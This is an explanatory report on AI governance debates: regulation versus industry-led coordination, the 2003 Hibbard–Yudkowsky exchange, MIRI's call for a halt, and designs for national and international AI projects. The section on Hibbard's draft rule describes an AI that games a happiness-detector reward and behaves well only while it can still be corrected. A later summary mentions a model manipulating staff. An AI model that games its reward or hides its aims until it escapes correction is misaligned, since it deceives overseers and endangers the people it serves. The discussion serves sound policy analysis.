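# Regulation or industry leadership first in a coordinated AI project, and whether early regulation distracts from safety research

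## The two questions and the terms they need

At the end of 2026, a handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to release each new one first. Many people inside and outside those companies would prefer future, more powerful systems to come from a coordinated project. This report uses that term for any arrangement in which the main developers build advanced AI jointly or under shared limits, such as a joint laboratory or a set of common standards among rivals.

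People who agree on that much still disagree about how to get there. Supporters of the regulation-first view think binding public rules, and the bodies to enforce them, should exist before advanced AI does and should shape who builds it. Supporters of the industry-led view think developers should set the standards and do the coordinating, and governments should ratify or assist later. In a second disagreement, some people think early work on regulation, or even early talk of it, draws effort away from the technical problem of making AI safe, while others think rules are part of the solution. The two disagreements are easy to confuse because "regulate now" and "get on with the research" sound like rival answers to a single question.

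### The basic terms

A frontier developer is an organization that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The usual examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are research problems, while the third is a decision. Much of the dispute over regulation concerns whether developers hold a model back by choice or because a law compels them.

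A race is a competition in which being first is worth so much that developers gain by cutting safety. In the present race, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. He also writes of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety to attract staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the employers they turned down. He grants that a company influences its rivals most when it leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic runs both races at once, and so draws its rivals into both.

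Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, with varying degrees of human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, use the phrase for systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei separates ordinary AI assistance from "full" recursive self-improvement, where an AI builds its successor without human involvement. The term matters here because, if models build models, one generation may follow another faster than a legislature can write a statute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello.

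A voluntary commitment is a published promise by a developer that no public authority can enforce as law. A binding rule is one that a public authority can enforce, for example by imposing a fine or blocking a release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is a voluntary commitment. Duball's headline describes its commitments as "morally binding" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) noted that it has no penalties. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

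On 3 December, the White House and the signatories set deadlines for some of the accord's promises. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make these promises easier to check but don't make them binding, and nobody can fine a company under the accord for missing one.

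### Order: who moves first

The question of order is whether binding rules come before the project, or developers coordinate first and governments follow. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two rival companies leaned toward different answers within hours of each other.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits, which could loosen over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the two men did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.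 The proposal is close to a pure case of developers coordinating first, though in September Altman had also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries.

Amodei addressed Congress. He wants the government to have authority to block training runs and releases because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

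Both companies worry that a cautious laboratory will fall behind a careless one. In passages reprinted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution does not become a competitive disadvantage. Amodei fears that a single company outside the rules could endanger the public. They disagree about who can make the least cautious company keep to the limit. An agreement with no enforcer lasts only as long as every member finds it worth keeping, and the reason to want an agreement is that some members may not.

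People can also agree on what the rules should contain and still disagree about this. In July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and one body to set standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they disagreed about how much power the federal government should hold.

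"First" is ambiguous once development is under way. In September, Anthropic promised on its own to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. The White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry, and by the end of November Amodei had put embedded evaluators on his list for a statute. The industry-led sequence therefore ended in a request for binding law. For systems that companies are already building, a regulation-first position can only mean rules before the next level of capability. Representative Greg Casar, who said of Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), goes further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

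The question is urgent in December 2026 because the heads of the leading laboratories now ask for limits while the American administration opposes binding ones. Hassabis joined the calls of 30 November by endorsing a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal, with no new laws. Trump had called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his stance even with Xi Jinping's. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). At home his administration has spent a year trying to override the states' AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency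 statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress may now push for regulation, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate by the count of Lau and colleagues. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that new AI legislation would have to survive a presidential veto, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override one. Meanwhile, the companies continue to train models, with some voluntary pauses.

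### Attention: what early policy work costs

The question of attention is whether early work on regulation reduces the technical safety work that researchers finish before a dangerous system arrives. The amount they finish is, very roughly, the rate of research multiplied by the time available. The distraction claim is that work on regulation lowers the rate, because people who draft rules are not running experiments. A rule that slows development increases the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) based his September appeal on this second effect, and wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

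As an invented example, if policy work takes 5 per cent of the research effort and the resulting rule lengthens the time available by 10 per cent, the total amount of research is 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times what it would have been, a gain of 4.5 per cent. If the rule never passes, the 5 per cent is lost. The calculation also assumes that an extra month of research on today's models is worth as much as a month on the more capable ones that follow, which some alignment researchers would dispute.

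Someone's view on whether regulation or industry leadership should come first does not determine their view on whether early regulation distracts from safety research. An official might want a licensing agency to exist before anyone starts a coordinated project, but expect that project in fifteen years. Very few people could say today what a licence should test for, and she would rather they spent the next ten years on alignment research. She is firmly regulation-first, but she thinks work on regulation now is too early and takes effort away from research. The head of a laboratory might want rivals to settle limits among themselves and bring government in at the end. His policy staff are lawyers and former diplomats who would not otherwise be doing alignment research, so he thinks their work takes nothing away from it.

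Amodei treats technical methods, decisions about a company's own pace, and advocacy for public guardrails as parts of one strategy. This is easier for a company than for an individual, because a company can hire people for all three, while a researcher who spends a day responding to a consultation has one less day for research.

### Three complaints under one word

"Distraction" is a loose word, and critics of early regulation can mean at least three things by it.

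Critics who call early regulation a distraction may mean that it takes resources from safety research, which is a claim about displacement. To support it, they have to show that people, money or hours moved from alignment research into policy and that nothing replaced them. The quality of the rules doesn't affect this claim, since even an excellent statute might have taken too much from research.

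They may mean that regulation is premature, because nobody understands the technology well enough to write good rules. This objection would hold even if policy work used no resources. OpenAI's proposal gives it some support. The company suggests tracking capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but calls this only its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If a leading developer has only an approximate measure and no figure for the first limit, legislators will struggle to do better. Treebeard's reply is that when an institution takes years to build, somebody has to start before knowing exactly what it will enforce.

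Or they may mean that regulation is harmful. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. VandeHei and Allen reported his argument that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Vice-President JD Vance was similarly suspicious, saying that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Meta's argument is more about the country than about small competitors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a claim that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed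 "even by a month".

Sacks's point about fixed costs is weaker against Amodei's outline than against regulation in general because, as Diario TI reported, the outline covers only frontier companies. The maker of a small custom model would have no obligations under it. But that exemption may not last. Safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and a law written to address that risk would cover the firms Sacks has in mind. A growing young company would also face the full cost as soon as it qualified as a frontier company.

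The three complaints are in tension if a critic makes them all at once. The complaint about resources is strongest if the policy effort fails, because research then lost resources without any law to show for it. The complaint about harm requires the effort to succeed, since a rule can't burden anyone until it takes effect. Evidence for one of these two complaints may therefore count against the other.

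### The complaint about present harms

Other critics use the same word to make nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm AI is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. An engineer at the security company Surfshark told TechRadar that warnings of a threat to humanity can amount to a "marketing move", and pointed to automated scams and intimidation. *The Other AIs*, published in The Contrarian, argued that the more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it.

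This argument differs from the claim that early regulation distracts from safety research, and doesn't support it. These critics say that alarm about the future distracts from scrutiny of companies' present conduct, and they count alignment research as part of the distraction. The Contrarian calls the industry's obsession with this research "mighty convenient" for the people who make and profit from the technology. The critics don't want less regulation, either. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* asks who approves a system's deployment, who checks its outputs and who answers for its failures, all of which a rule could settle today.

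Whether alarm about the future crowds out attention to the present is a factual question, and the critics' own account is mixed. The Contrarian's writer complains about the hype but also calls its latest wave good news, because more lawmakers are now talking seriously about the need for regulation.

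## The 2003 dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued by email about whether governments should regulate AI developers. Both expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that any rules a legislature passed would make things worse. They wrote to two mailing lists, AGI and SL4, whose members discussed the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels. Neither could point to a working system, so they argued mostly about what companies, researchers and legislators would do if one became feasible.

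Twenty years later, Yudkowsky's institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wanted governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Comparing this position with its earlier opposition to regulation shows which assumptions it had to abandon before it could put governance first.

### The case against regulation

Hibbard was attacking *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document in which Yudkowsky (2001) described how to build "Friendly" AI, meaning a machine that wants to be good to people and keeps wanting it while it rewrites itself. In the passage on regulation, which Hibbard cites as section 4.2.1, Yudkowsky predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

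Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to be able to handle safety. He thought a committee would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible. He granted that a review board that understood less than the average researcher could still do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the better projects, and he preferred to trust the process that put the smartest people in the lead.

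Yudkowsky also thought a committee would find unbreakable restraints plausible, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Every proposal he had heard was of this kind, and he thought such restraints were useless against a machine able to redesign itself. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote.

Yudkowsky thought even a correct theory would be hard to enforce, and compared enforcing it to requiring programmers by law to write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). Programmers who understand the idea will try to do it anyway, and the law can only force the others to write code that looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that courts could check objectively and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He also expected politics to slow the research, because people would use influence where they had previously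 used arguments. This is an early version of the claim that regulation distracts from safety research, although he was concerned about interference with researchers rather than the loss of their time.

Yudkowsky also rejected a ban. Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, had argued in 2000 that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that advocates of a ban first try worldwide renunciation of nuclear weapons as a test case. His own policy was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want and speeding it up. Selective support begins to help with its first supporter, whereas a law does nothing until its backers have enough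 political power to pass it.

Yudkowsky's argument about bright researchers holds only while the cleverest team, rather than the one with the most computers, wins the race to build AI. He stated this condition a few pages earlier. More computing power lowers the intelligence needed to build an AI, but not the intelligence needed to work out a theory of Friendliness. If funding turned out to matter more than talent, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI developers had accepted a workable theory.

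### Who decides what an AI values

Hibbard expected the team with the most computers to win. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) argued that the corporations and governments that build the largest AIs would decide those AIs' values, whatever their researchers preferred. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power.

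Hibbard accepted that the breakthroughs would come from individuals, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But he thought others would get hold of their ideas, because researchers publish their work, do it for hire or sell it, and a government can seize it, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the dangerous systems to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. That forecast has held up, since the frontier developers of 2026 are among the best-funded companies in the world.

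He concluded from this that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make these organizations protect the general interest. An agency would have to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as regulators already dealt with unsafe cars and pollution. He expected researchers to resist this as interference with their work, and he thought some on the SL4 list already had.

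Yudkowsky replied within hours, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that Hibbard had picked the wrong danger. He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." Someone who knew how to give an AI any set of values could just as easily give it values that represented the whole species, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with that understanding would use it for something as petty as profit. Someone without it would get an AI that did not do what its makers thought they had told it to. He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

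He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone works from much the same theory.
- AIs improve gradually and at similar rates, so no "first" AI pulls away from the rest.
- Giving an AI a morality is easy.
- A government employee can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
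- AIs will differ in ways that officials can understand and that set society against their builders, and settling those conflicts is worth more than the builders' greater competence.

In his reply of 11 May, Hibbard disowned several of these views, saying he had never called safe AI easy or claimed that an AI's goals would be short-term. He did believe that powerful organizations would obtain the essential algorithms, because nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long. He also expected officials to be able to regulate AI designs, since they already regulated the design of nuclear plants. He still thought a profit-seeking AI might work exactly as its owners intended while harming everyone else.

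Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought a company that built a powerful AI to maximize profit would be a menace. Hibbard feared that the company would succeed, while Yudkowsky feared that it would fail and kill everyone. On either view, the public would be better off if somebody could stop it. Yudkowsky called it hopeless to force a person who opposed Friendly AI to build one. Preventing that person from building any AI is a different task and much easier to specify. He didn't discuss it in this exchange, having already dismissed a general ban in 2001.

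### "Name one specific regulation"

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI developer on the list, suggested that the disagreement was really about how fast AI would advance. In a "hard takeoff", one system improves itself so fast that nobody outside the project has time to react. In a "soft takeoff", progress is gradual enough for regulation and peer review to have some effect. Hibbard agreed that timing was central. In a message on 26 May he guessed that real machine intelligence was decades away, and that the singularity would come years or decades after that.

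Hibbard set out three choices: prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and that the public would never tolerate unregulated AI once machines began to surprise people. He therefore wanted binding rules before the singularity, but he thought 2003 was too early for them. With nothing near real intelligence in any laboratory, he wrote, regulation "would be counter-productive". This meant his proposal threatened his opponents' current research less than they seemed to think.

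Hibbard replied to the worry about outlaw projects that they would have to hide their computers, designers and network access, while a government could outspend anyone else. He had no comparable reply about countries that refused to regulate. He called that "a disturbing problem" and hoped the world would be more cooperative by then.

The same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard answered on 29 May. He warned that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and said he was arguing for regulation because having no rules was dangerous, not because he was confident in his own. His draft covered any learning machine that ran at or above a set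 speed of N mathematical operations per second. The only initial reinforcement value it allowed such a machine was human happiness.

A reinforcement value is the signal that a learning system tries to increase, roughly what researchers now call a reward. Hibbard defined learning as a change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. Specialists in human behaviour would measure happiness by training a program to recognize it in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that the limit, N, might be about 10¹⁵, high enough to spare ordinary computing but low enough to catch anything much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn. Other harmless programs above the limit could apply for an exemption and submit to inspection.

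He then described a strict and a looser way of enforcing the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. Company employees could work in it alongside government staff, several designs could compete, and its large budget would draw talented designers away from illegal projects. Under the looser version, the government would also license private projects, with inspectors working inside the design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. (Anthropic's embedded evaluators of 2026 occupy a similar position, but by the company's own choice.) In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of every design.

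Hibbard proposed using hardware to find violators. Although chips are everywhere, few factories make them, so a government could require manufacturers to build a control into every chip above a certain power. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would shut down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. He set the cut-off at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit, N. With N at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cut-off would be 10¹² or 10¹¹, so anyone using only uncontrolled chips would need at least 1,000 or 10,000 of them to reach N. He also suggested that police could recruit informers among the designers, and that treaties could create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

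Much of this is specific enough to meet the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge. The number would have needed revising, since a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs close to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Hibbard expected surprises of this sort, and one of his "wild cards" was a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, which his rule would have missed.

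### An enforceable rule that prescribes something unsafe

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness requirement the same day. As Hibbard quotes him, he said that an AI could satisfy it with "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The AI is rewarded whenever a program detects signs of happiness. While it is weak, the easiest way for it to get more reward may be to make people's lives better. Once it is powerful enough, drugging people is easier, and filling the world with tiny smiling mannequins yields far more detections than any human population could. The rule would appear to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight.

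An inspector could correctly confirm that the machine learns, that it exceeds the threshold and that the approved happiness detector is its only source of reward, and then issue the certificate without detecting the fault. Watching the machine operate would not reveal the fault either, because it would behave well for as long as anyone could still correct it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had doubted that a law could be both checkable in court and sufficient for safety. Hibbard made his rule checkable by basing it on something measurable, which was only a sign of what he wanted.

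Hibbard replied on 30 May that this described a crude stimulus-response machine, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent AI would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

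This shows that a capable AI would understand what people mean by happiness, but not that it would pursue happiness in that sense. The detector would still issue the reward, and an AI with an excellent model of the world would also know what triggers the detector. Hibbard had a stronger objection to the institute's own guidelines, which used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them. A company with other motives could interpret those words however it liked. Yudkowsky had already conceded that his theory was incomplete.

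Yudkowsky's objection applies only to what the draft required of an AI's goals. A government could still combine the draft's threshold, licences, chip controls and inspectors with a different requirement or a plain prohibition. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture if he were in the habit of trying to pass regulations. Hibbard retorted that this would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

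By then the argument had turned to democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. Three years later he was still asking how a safe design would reach developers who did not want it. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would it enforce its design without governments? "Selective support" does not answer that question, because it cannot bind projects that it fails to persuade.

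### Paying for safety research instead

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, based a proposal on the idea that a government unable to write good rules might still be able to recognize good research. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of bans and heavy regulation. He argued that countries would not give up a technology with military uses, and that nobody could verify it if they did, because AI research "can be done in a garage" while a nuclear bomb needs large facilities. But he still wanted government to be involved, whereas he took the Singularity Institute to be recommending that it stay out.

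McGinnis proposed that the United States fund friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health fund medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review applications and choose projects that promised both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. He preferred grants even to a prize, because a prize needs a clearly defined goal and the government lacked an adequate definition of friendly AI. If the funded projects stayed ahead, their systems could help guard against less friendly ones.

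Grants avoid the worst of what Yudkowsky feared from a review board, because a mistaken panel wastes some money but does not impose its mistake on every laboratory. They also fund safety research directly. But a panel has no power over a developer that doesn't need its money, and that is the developer Hibbard was worried about. The plan would also speed up AI in general, because the panels would select for progress as well as safety. McGinnis's garage is a poor description of frontier development today. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and an operation of that size is much easier to find than a garage.

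### From research first to an international halt

For most of the next two decades, the institute did roughly what Yudkowsky had recommended in 2001. By MIRI's account, it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, turned to the theoretical foundations of alignment in 2013, and did more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. It changed course in mid-2023 and announced this in early 2024.

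In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, and MIRI's policy objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. According to a footnote in the update, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment.

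One reader objected in the comments that MIRI would probably fail to gain political influence and would succeed only in "dissuading people from doing technical research". Later in 2024, in a forum discussion under a post by Roko, a MIRI staff member wrote that alignment research continued there, "though much less than before". Policy work did displace research at this one organization. MIRI chose this deliberately because it had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time.

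Barnett and Scher's May 2025 agenda sets out what MIRI would like governments to prepare. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring and restricting dangerous AI development. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that uses this machinery and might last for decades. They compare this course with three others. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development everywhere. Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, in which private companies build AI with little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, countries restrain one another by threatening to damage rival projects. Barnett and Scher's ratings of these courses are their own judgements.

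| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Like the National Project, Hibbard's strict version would put a government in charge of building the technology, but he also wanted treaties and international inspection.

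Two of the premises of 2001 had changed. Yudkowsky had expected the best researchers to be ahead and to have a fair chance of solving the safety problem, but MIRI no longer thinks anyone will solve it in time. He had also ruled out a worldwide stop. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes the institute as more hopeful about one, though only "relatively speaking". Someone who is more optimistic about alignment, or still doubts that rival states would comply, could accept everything else MIRI believes and reject its conclusion.

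The purpose of the law changed too. A halt does not have to define a safe AI, so the mannequin objection does not apply to it. A government would need to recognize dangerous development and stop it, which is closer to counting chips than to judging a machine's morals. Yudkowsky's old challenge still applies to the details, and Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 research questions includes basic ones such as which computers governments would have to monitor once a halt began.

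MIRI still expects catastrophe mainly from builders who do not understand what they are building, and it still has little faith in legislatures. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, it worries that most laws meant to keep humanity alive will be "ground down into ineffective compromises", and says that policymakers will pass strong enough ones only if they truly understand the threat. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted to see Congress understand the theory before he made any plans that relied on it. MIRI now spends much of its effort trying to get policymakers to understand the threat.

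Of the three choices Hibbard listed in May 2003, the institute moved from leaving AI alone to prohibiting it, at least until the science matures. It did not adopt the regulated development he wanted. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had both called prohibition impossible. But Barnett and Scher want to study largely the same measures for enforcing a halt that Hibbard sketched when Yudkowsky challenged him to name a regulation, including controls on specialized chips, monitoring of large computers, and international agreements.

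## Who builds and who sets the rules: the forms a coordinated project can take

When Hibbard tried to write an enforceable rule in 2003, he also had to decide who would build AI under it, and he sketched both a government project and a system of licensed private projects. Newer proposals offer more options, and most are named after an older institution. A "Manhattan Project for AI" would be a national programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that several countries own together, like the particle-physics centre near Geneva. An "Intelsat for AI" would copy the consortium of governments that built a worldwide network of communications satellites and earned its members a return.

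In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would instead let people and governments everywhere buy shares in private AI companies, which would operate under their host country's rules. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at essentially any mental task.) The loosest arrangement leaves rival companies as they are and binds them only to shared standards.

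Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, slightly prefers "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project for AI", but points out that either could refer to various things. A CERN for AI, for example, might absorb the private laboratories or work beside them, and it might sell its models or give them away. The designs are easier to compare on four practical points than by name.

| Design | Who owns and runs the work | Who sets limits | What must exist first | Developers who stay out |
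|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project (Manhattan) | One government, with contractors | The same government | A political decision, public money and legal power over companies or chips | Domestic rivals may lose access to computing power; foreign rivals carry on |
| International laboratory (CERN) | Member governments | Member governments | An agreement, a shared budget and a site | Carry on, unless a separate treaty stops them |
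| Consortium (Intelsat) | Member governments as shareholders | Members, voting largely by investment | A treaty and money from each member | Carry on, and may form a rival consortium |
| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | The host government | Little that is new, apart from stronger protection for investors | Compete freely, or face a licensing ban if the host chooses a single company |
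| Rivals under shared standards | Each company separately | The companies, or a body they accept | Agreed standards and a way to check them | Carry on, unless a law covers them |

None of these arrangements by itself stops outsiders from competing. Bostrom concedes this about his own model and about the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models. Getting to a single project requires a further measure, such as a licence that only one developer can hold, or a treaty in which countries agree to close their own projects. A plan that begins with a new laboratory or company therefore still needs regulation at some point if its purpose is to prevent a race.

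### A government that builds AI and restrains itself

In a national project, the government goes first, but as a builder rather than a regulator. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government might not have to nationalize any companies to run such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive make companies accept defence contracts and lets the president direct the supplies those contracts need. If the government used these powers on computing capacity, there might not be enough left for anyone else to train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether the Act could be used this broadly in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

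Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is wise. She assumes that it has happened and, drawing on interviews with specialists, asks what would make it less dangerous. Outside regulation is weak here because the body that would normally regulate the developer is now the developer. She proposes seven internal safeguards:

- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. They also have a protected channel for dissent.
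- Both junior staff and leaders can pause development, and it must stop at fixed risk thresholds.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects the main decisions.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates how large the risk is.
- A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and plans for crises, including the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
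- A research group develops ways to verify an international agreement that limits AI.
- The board sets limits on how much research AI systems may do for the project, and staff plan how to use those systems for safety work.

The pause procedure is the most concrete of these. Anyone on a technical team could halt a training run by going to one designated person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota's assembly-line workers can similarly pull a cord to stop the line. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say.

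The board would also vote at checkpoints, such as before a training run and before the project's own staff start to use the new model. To proceed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and win a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that a project following her standard would probably have to pause.

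A single project could at least apply one set of thresholds to everyone in it, which separate companies find hard to do. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. Centralization removes this pressure only between domestic companies. She expects that fear of a foreign adversary could still tempt the project's leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. If the project existed to win a race, they would face that temptation from the start.

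### Laboratories and consortia that countries share

Governments also go first in a joint laboratory, and several of them have to agree. According to Chatham House, European countries founded CERN in 1954 to pool expertise and money that none of them had alone. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed costing of an AI version. It puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30–35 billion over three years, with an itemized estimate of €31.5 billion.

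| Item | € billion | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 13 | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 | Room for 470 megawatts of computing equipment on one to five campuses |
| Interconnect | 5 | Fast links that let the chips work on one task |
| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | 1.5 | Three years of electricity |
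| Operations | 1 | Maintenance and administration |

(The stated assumptions imply closer to €0.9 billion for energy and €5.6 billion for interconnect, but the two differences cancel out.)

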